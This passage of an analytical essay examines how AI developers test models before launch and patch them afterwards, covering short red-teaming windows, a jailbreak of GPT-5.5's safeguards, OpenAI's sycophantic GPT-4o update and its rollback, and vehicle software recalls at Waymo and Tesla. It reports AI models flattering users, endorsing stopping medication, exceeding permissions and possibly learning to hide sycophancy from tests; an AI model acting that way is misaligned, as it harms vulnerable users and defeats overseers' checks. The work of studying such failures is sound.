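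Outside experts may then red-team the model, meaning they try to make it misbehave. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that outside testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Most testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers, which is an unreliable way to find backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves).

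Outside testers can't stop a launch. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix. The fix may well have worked, but the institute could not properly test the final version before OpenAI released it, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public has only the company's word.

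Governments have had more influence over launches than testers have. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

The last checks involve real users. In an A/B test, the company gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. This shows whether people like the model, so it can miss faults that people enjoy, such as flattery. It can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no case of it.

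If a fault occurs about once in 100,000 conversations, a staged rollout can reveal it after fewer cases than a full launch. A first stage of a million conversations should produce about ten cases, whereas going straight to 100 million would produce about 1,000. The company can pause at any stage, but the smaller stage helps only if the company waits long enough to spot ten strange conversations among a million. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. A few days is long enough to notice crashes and obvious misbehaviour, but probably not slower harms.

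### How long outside testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 but only days with o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that eight people familiar with the matter described less thorough testing with fewer resources to the newspaper.

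Published records show a less regular pattern. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists testing times from companies' safety documents and testers' reports. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
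| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

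METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. The time testers had with OpenAI's models rose during 2025 and then fell. Testers had about a week with Anthropic's models until Opus 4.6, when they had much less. The comparison is rough because the testers differ and many companies don't publish testing times.

Nearly all the testing windows are well short of the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests. Only GPT-5's comes close, because METR first got access four weeks before launch. Short windows can leave questions unanswered. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

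Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer window also has a drawback, because a model may change so much during 20 business days that testers end up examining a different version from the one the company releases. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, for example. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final version and the model's unedited reasoning. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

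AI companies decide which outside evaluators get access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that this access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly chose not to give the UK institute their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In the same week, Anthropic had METR and another outside group test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, though people question the evaluators' methods and independence (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

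### Safety reports, known faults and repairs after launch

Some safety evidence appears only after a launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It published its separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model on February 10, according to the system card's list of changes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a version dated February 11. METR found most of the evidence clear, but thought more analysis would have helped in some places. Its review came too late to influence the decision to release, though the delay doesn't prove that Anthropic tested late, since the company may have finished most of its analysis before launch.

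OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day the model launched. The company also tests some updates to models already in use. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports safety results for an October update, covering subjects such as jailbreaks, mental health and deception. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed within six weeks. A company that relied only on patches would have little reason to publish so much.

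Patches can also make earlier tests out of date. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers tell the public about changes after release. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. From May 2024, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. The study covered only public information, so a company could be keeping careful records in private.

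Outside researchers can have trouble repeating a test of an AI model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an attempt to audit four models twice. By the second round, three were no longer available under the same name or by the same route.

Companies also keep serving models that they know have faults. OpenAI was still serving GPT-5.6 Sol when it published the 48% figure, and relied on its product safeguards to stop the model from exceeding its permissions. Anthropic similarly relied on a system prompt to address the drug advice in Claude Fable 5. Keeping these models available could be reasonable if the safeguards work.

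Repair times vary widely. OpenAI undid the April 2025 update within days, but Anthropic had not fully trained out the drug advice after almost three months, and the gap in its biological weapons filters lasted eleven months.

### Does shorter testing show confidence in patches?

A company that expects to patch its model has less reason to test it for long, but none of the studies and reports described here isolates this effect. Shorter testing could also have several other causes.

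Competition is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI responded the same day with two cheaper GPT-6 models (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). OpenAI must have had its models nearly ready, so the rivalry may have affected the launch date more than the testing. Commercial deadlines would look much the same from outside. Opus 5.5 came only three weeks after Claude Fable 5.1, and frequent releases leave less time to test each one, whatever the company thinks of patching after release.

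Shorter testing may not mean less care. An expert working through four scenarios a day would need 500 working days to cover the 2,000 in Anthropic's audit, but software can run them in parallel. The number of days spent testing therefore understates the care taken by a company that has automated its tests, although automation helps mainly with faults that someone already knows to look for.

Companies may also test less because they fear lawsuits. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company might then look for fewer faults and publish less about those it finds, even if it had no way to patch them.

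Companies that are confident they can patch faults after release should become less careful mainly about faults that are quick to fix, whereas a race to release should reduce care more broadly. OpenAI's practice in early 2025 fits the first pattern, since tests for serious misuse could block a launch but tests for deception could not. However, the severity of the harm explains this difference equally well, because helping someone build a weapon is much worse than inventing a fact. A better test would compare faults that do similar harm but differ in how easily the company can correct them.

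If confidence in patches reduces care, a company would test its open-weight models more thoroughly than its hosted ones, because it can't patch copies that others have downloaded. But open models also need extra tests. OpenAI says that a developer sharing weights should consider how malicious people could modify the model. A fair comparison would therefore count only the tests that apply to both kinds of release and use models of similar ability.

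Suppose a company spends 10 days testing a hosted model for rude answers, which it can fix after release with a new system prompt, and 10 days testing it for leaks of private data, which no patch can undo. For an open model, whose downloaded copies it can't patch, it spends 16 days on rudeness and 11 on leaks. A rival's launch or a fixed deadline would probably have shortened both kinds of testing, so the much larger difference for rudeness would suggest that the company tested the hosted model less because it could patch it later.

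The two releases should come from the same company, because companies differ so much in what they disclose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety content of the documents published with open models depends more on who made the model than on its popularity or technical features. Even then, public documents may not contain enough detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 such documents and found that information in safety-critical categories was often missing from more than half of them.

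The timing of cuts in testing could also help identify their cause. If competition is the cause, a company should test less when a rival is about to launch and return to its earlier level afterwards. If automation is the cause, testing should get shorter without more faults reaching users. If confidence in patches is the cause, testing should decrease after a company gets a faster way to correct its models, even when no rival is close to a launch. Checking this would require internal records of when each tool came into use and how many hours staff spent on each kind of test.

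## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

Outsiders know an unusual amount about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained its mistake in detail on May 2, a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what happened inside the company, based on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

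### How the model learned to flatter

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and some other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

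The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that look beneficial separately can do harm in combination, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.62. A second change that favours flattery just as much, also weighted at 30%, would have the same effect on its own. With both changes, the primary signal counts for only 40%, and the flattering answer scores 0.74 against 0.62 for the honest one.

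The system prompt probably contributed as well. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update first went out with a system message that had unintended effects. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker who claimed to have extracted the message said it included the instruction to "match the user's vibe".

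### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users. Staff came to call the best-performing version HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. By then, OpenAI treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure of success.

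Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers found the behaviour "slightly off" and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team complained on Slack but left the word "sycophancy" out of its formal feedback. But OpenAI is easier to excuse for overruling vague unease than for overruling a warning about a specific fault, especially one that its own Model Spec tells its models to avoid.

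OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the checks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against its testers' concerns. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

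### Four days in service

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Other reported answers were more dangerous, including one mentioned in Georgetown Law's brief that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

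OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and had decided by Sunday, April 27, to revert the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. A hacker said the new prompt told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The repair was quick because the fault was easy to see and many users found it irritating. An earlier warning had been much harder to interpret. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from delighted users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

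### What the rollback left in place

The rollback restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go further back because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but a milder form remained, and GPT-4o stayed the default model for about 100 more days.

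OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the latest GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it in August. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Months after the rollback, GPT-4o was therefore still giving such answers three to four times as often as GPT-5.

The rollback could not change conversations that had already taken place. Someone the chatbot had encouraged to stop taking a medicine might never learn that a faulty update had influenced the advice. Georgetown Law lists as an open question how OpenAI informed the people who received such answers.

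The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the problem lasted through the spring and summer, far longer than HH was in service. Their count can't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI had no better figure at first because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

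### Did OpenAI misread its evidence or have too little reason to look?

OpenAI presents the episode as a failure of measurement, in which its tests and user trials gave good results and it trusted them too much. A company that bore all the consequences of a bad launch could make the same mistake, because no one can tell from a user's rating whether an answer was better or just more pleasing. If this is the whole explanation, OpenAI needed a better test, and its ability to roll back the update had little to do with the error.

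OpenAI's later conduct partly supports this. It built a sycophancy score and trained GPT-5 to lower it, and on a fixed set of test conversations the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In the release model described earlier, a developer that has underestimated a harm takes more care once it learns how serious the harm is. But the scandal also meant that another flattering model would hurt OpenAI more, so a company that cared only about its own interests might have done the same.

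Testers had doubts before launch, but being able to reverse the update quickly reduced the expected harm of ignoring them. Suppose a company holds an update back whenever the chance of a serious fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds what the company would lose by waiting. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a fault it could not reverse might have lasted that long. With a rollback, HH was in service for about five days. If harm is proportional to time in service, the company can accept a chance of a fault 14 times as high. A company that would otherwise have waited at a 5% chance would now launch at anything up to 70%.

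That policy would be reasonable if the harm were small and stopped with the rollback. Here the harm was probably not small, given the advice that some users received, and it probably did not stop with the rollback, since some flattery remained in GG.

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way. Neither the company's account nor the Times investigation mentions the rollback as an argument for launching. The nearest thing is a remark by Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, who oversaw the update as head of ChatGPT, specialised in making a product that people wanted and "improving it on the fly". The option of a rollback can still influence a decision without anyone mentioning it, if it makes the launch seem minor. OpenAI didn't announce this update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

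OpenAI's choices about what to measure are stronger evidence that incentives mattered. From early 2023 it paid an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, but two years later it still had no launch test for sycophancy, which its own rules prohibited. Its staff had worried since 2020 about emotionally vulnerable people relying on its models. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

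The company benefits when users return more often, but return rates may be a poor sign of whether users are better off. In research that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in autumn 2024, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way a rise in daily visits is an ambiguous result.

OpenAI misread its evidence, but it had also collected much better evidence about what it stood to gain than about what users stood to lose. It would have had the same reason to do so if it couldn't have patched the model later. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer takes less care over harm that falls on others, but only suggestive evidence that being able to roll back the update made OpenAI less careful. Internal records could provide more evidence. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys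 general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company had published figures on GPT-4o's sycophancy the day it removed the model, so it knew about the sycophancy when it brought the model back.

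Resistance continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and these were the most common:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
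|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |

Some posts gave two reasons. Only 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. The sample included only people who used a campaign's hashtag, so it shows why campaigners cared but not how many other users agreed with them.

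The threat to withdraw a faulty product weakens as people come to depend on it. It was weaker still for GPT-4o because some users were probably attached to the sycophancy itself, or at least to a warmth that OpenAI had trouble separating from it. People can come to defend a model because it flatters them, which makes it harder to withdraw the longer it stays in service.

OpenAI first tried to compromise. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. This limited the harm GPT-4o could do, but Wu found that such interventions became a separate grievance. OpenAI also made newer models warmer and let people choose among personalities.

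On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users the Times reported, about 800,000 people were still choosing it. Posts in Wu's sample peaked around the retirement, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of the model. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It managed to withdraw the model six months after its first attempt, and only after most users had switched to something else.

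### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI made its promises in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a more detailed account published a few days later, on May 2. Public evidence on whether it kept those promises is uneven.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Let faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch, even when user trials look good | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
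| Test for sycophancy before launch | It published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | It published a set of such tests in 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | It announced a subtle change to GPT-5's tone |
| Give users more control over personality | Users could choose among several by autumn 2025 |
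| Let volunteers try some updates before launch | Unclear |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in decisions | Unclear |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback | Mixed |

The first promise matters most, and the best evidence that OpenAI has kept it is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over its declining honesty. But a decline in honesty can show up in test scores, so the cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to also block a launch when the scores are good and only the testers are uneasy, as happened in April 2025.

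The promise to test for sycophancy has a longer record. OpenAI had no such test when it launched HH. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, it made the model friendlier and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the notice. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut poor responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

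These are all OpenAI's own measurements. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The later documents contain more detail but don't provide that verification. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who tried GPT-5 soon after its release, wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that its sycophancy "still isn't great".

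OpenAI's record on user feedback is less reassuring. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* summarises. According to the same report, as reposted by Low (2025), relying on user feedback had earlier given GPT-4o a "wow" increase in daily users, and Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

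OpenAI can use this feedback without repeating its mistake if its sycophancy tests catch the flattery that the feedback encourages. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that the tests might miss it, because training a model not to flatter people may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

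## Over-the-air recalls and the validation of vehicle software

OpenAI decided for itself how to correct GPT-4o and how much to tell people about it. Carmakers must report dangerous software faults to the government, even if they can repair every car overnight with an over-the-air update, a software change sent to a vehicle without a workshop visit. These updates have therefore left a much better public record than patches to chatbots.

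### How a US recall works

No US agency approves a car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterwards if they don't. A manufacturer that discovers a breach of a standard, or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, must notify NHTSA, write to the owners and repair the vehicles for free. NHTSA publishes the notice, and if it later doubts that the repair worked, it can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

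Recall repairs traditionally required a trip to a dealer. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA who now advises carmakers, explained in Bloomberg Law that dealer repairs are costly for the manufacturer and normally leave a large share of the faulty cars unrepaired, because many owners never come in. A remote repair costs less and probably reaches far more cars. NHTSA recorded five over-the-air recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024. Those 24 covered 6,769,773 vehicles, nearly a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year.

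The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that a remote update is still a recall, though some people have suggested otherwise, because an easy repair doesn't make the fault any less dangerous. He distinguishes physical recalls from virtual ones, which require nothing from the owner and are likely to have a completion rate approaching 100%. He also points out that virtual recalls change the manufacturer's decisions. It may have seconds rather than weeks to decide whether to disable a faulty feature, limit it, or leave it on until a fix is ready, and it must then decide how much to test the fix.

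An update that improves an already reasonably safe car is not a recall, and the manufacturer has no duty to report it. The line between an improvement and a safety repair is often unclear, and Raviv advises companies to treat doubtful cases as recalls. A company that classes them as improvements avoids publicity, so the official recall count includes only the faults that someone classed as dangerous.

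Cheaper recalls could weaken the case for testing. Suppose a carmaker has sold 280,000 cars, about the average for an over-the-air recall in 2024. A workshop repair costs $150 a car and 70% of owners bring their cars in, so a recall costs about $29 million. A remote repair costs $2 million in total. A $5 million test would cut the chance of a defect from 30% to 10%. With workshop repairs, the test saves the company an expected $5.9 million, which is more than it costs. With remote repairs, it saves an expected $0.4 million, so the company will skip it unless avoiding lawsuits and lost customers is worth at least another $4.6 million. But a workshop recall would leave 84,000 cars with the fault, so drivers could still be better off with the remote repair.

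### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns all of them and can update them remotely, which makes it the carmaker most like an AI developer that hosts its own model.

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its taxis' failures to follow this rule to a software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, and as a result it sometimes classified a waiting taxi as blocking the school bus. The taxi then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from a combination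 of changes, since the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

The fault appeared only when the system concluded that the taxi was in the way. A simulated stop for a school bus seems an obvious test for any new version, but it could have missed the fault if the vehicles were in slightly different positions. Waymo does not say in its report what it tested before the release.

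Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta, where a taxi stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report about the Atlanta incident.

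Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the correction, then updated the fleet in stages between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The repair took 56 days from the first known case, and 38 of those passed before Waymo decided to send it. At NHTSA's estimate of two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days. Remote updating speeds up only the delivery, which still took 18 days here because Waymo, probably sensibly, checked the fix and released it gradually.

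On December 2, Waymo's safety board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated their software, so it had no other owners to notify and no repairs left to make. In an earlier recall, the gap between repair and recall was longer. According to NHTSA (2025), by December 26, 2024, Waymo had repaired 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains and gates, but it reported the recall only in May 2025.

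### Why incidents continued after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo taxis passing its stopped buses. According to The Robot Report, the district told Waymo that five of these happened after the company gave assurances that new software would solve the problem, and asked it to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it would do so. Waymo declined and said that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

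On January 12, 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars when the software is unsure, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this account. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

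The software update could not have prevented this mistake, because the taxi had stopped and the remote assistant, who serves as a backstop, then gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had described the behaviour as fixed after repairing only one of its causes.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

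The finding that most incidents came after the fix is less damning than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost 51 weeks after that. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 85% would have come after the fix. A bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen by more than 80%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the true share is unknown because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The agency may have collected most of its reports in the first few months, which would make the comparison worse for Waymo.

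Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a taxi can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

Waymo also points to its general safety record. By its own comparisons, its taxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NHTSA is separately investigating a taxi that hit a child near an elementary school in January 2026, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries.

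If the figures are roughly right, they are a strong argument for keeping the taxis on the road while Waymo fixes their faults, because many of the passengers would otherwise ride with a more dangerous human driver. They are a much weaker argument for the August release, because Waymo could have kept running the previous version of its software, which did not have the fault.

### Restricting the cars before a fix exists

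Waymo handled its next faults differently. On April 20, 2026, an empty taxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company recalled 3,791 vehicles before it had a software remedy. In a letter headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and told Waymo to amend its report.

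Freeway construction zones proved harder. In April, six taxis in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned roadworks, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

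The fault came back, and Waymo counted eight entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, then three more on November 9, reports Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A day later, a taxi tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" that had persisted despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and was still working on a remedy at the end of November. It issued another recall the same day for taxis that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, but it had already fixed that fault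 with an update.

| Fault | First known case | Restriction on driving | Software fix in all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | September 22, 2025 | None | November 17, 2025 |
| Flooded fast roads | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Not ready in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | April, then May 19 | June 29, 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | November 2026 | Not ready by November 30, 2026 |

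A restriction is a partial withdrawal that protects people immediately. The company loses trips while it lasts, which gives it a reason to find a good fix but also to declare the fix good enough. Cost may explain why Waymo limited driving near floods within hours but refused to do so for school buses. Floods are local and brief, whereas children travel to school across the city during the morning rush on most weekdays.

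Waymo also reacted less quickly when incidents were spread out. It left the freeways in May after incidents involving seven taxis in one day, but in the autumn it kept driving on them through eight incidents over five weeks. In California, where a company needs a state permit to run driverless cars, it stopped only when the state's motor vehicle department restricted it. The department will keep the restriction in place until Waymo corrects the problems. The threat of withdrawal was easier to carry out here than in most cases because passengers could still get a taxi that used ordinary streets.

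### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Unlike Waymo, Tesla sells its cars and depends on their drivers to pay attention while its Autopilot system steers and controls speed. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The company did not agree with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on whether the driver was attentive.

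NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The same day, it opened a recall query into the remedy because updated cars had also crashed and its own early tests of them had raised concerns. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. It also questioned why Tesla had made other updates that seemed to address the same problem without including them in the recall. By late 2025, the agency had not announced a conclusion.

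The update may have reached almost every car, but a high completion rate is a poor measure of success when the fault lies partly in how people respond to the system. Unlike a replaced brake hose, a warning works only if the driver heeds it, and a driver who believes the recall has made Autopilot safe might pay even less attention.

The Tesla and Waymo cases both show that installing a repair is much easier than establishing that it works. They provide less evidence about testing before release. Tesla's critics wanted a design with stricter limits on where and how people could use Autopilot, and more testing would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on the results.

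### Checks before an update

In Europe, an approval authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156 extends this to software. The European Union has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must show the authority that it has a sound system for managing updates, and must renew its certificate for that system at least every three years. It must record which of the car's systems each update could affect and confirm that the new software has passed verification and validation. If an update affects something the authority approved, such as the braking or steering, the manufacturer may need a further approval before sending it. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or to a safe state.

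This mainly checks the manufacturer's procedures. The authority doesn't repeat the tests for every update, so a company that tests the wrong things can still comply. A rule like this might have caught the problem in Waymo's August release if it had required the company to check what else a change in prediction would affect, but it would not have required the company to simulate a taxi in front of a school bus.

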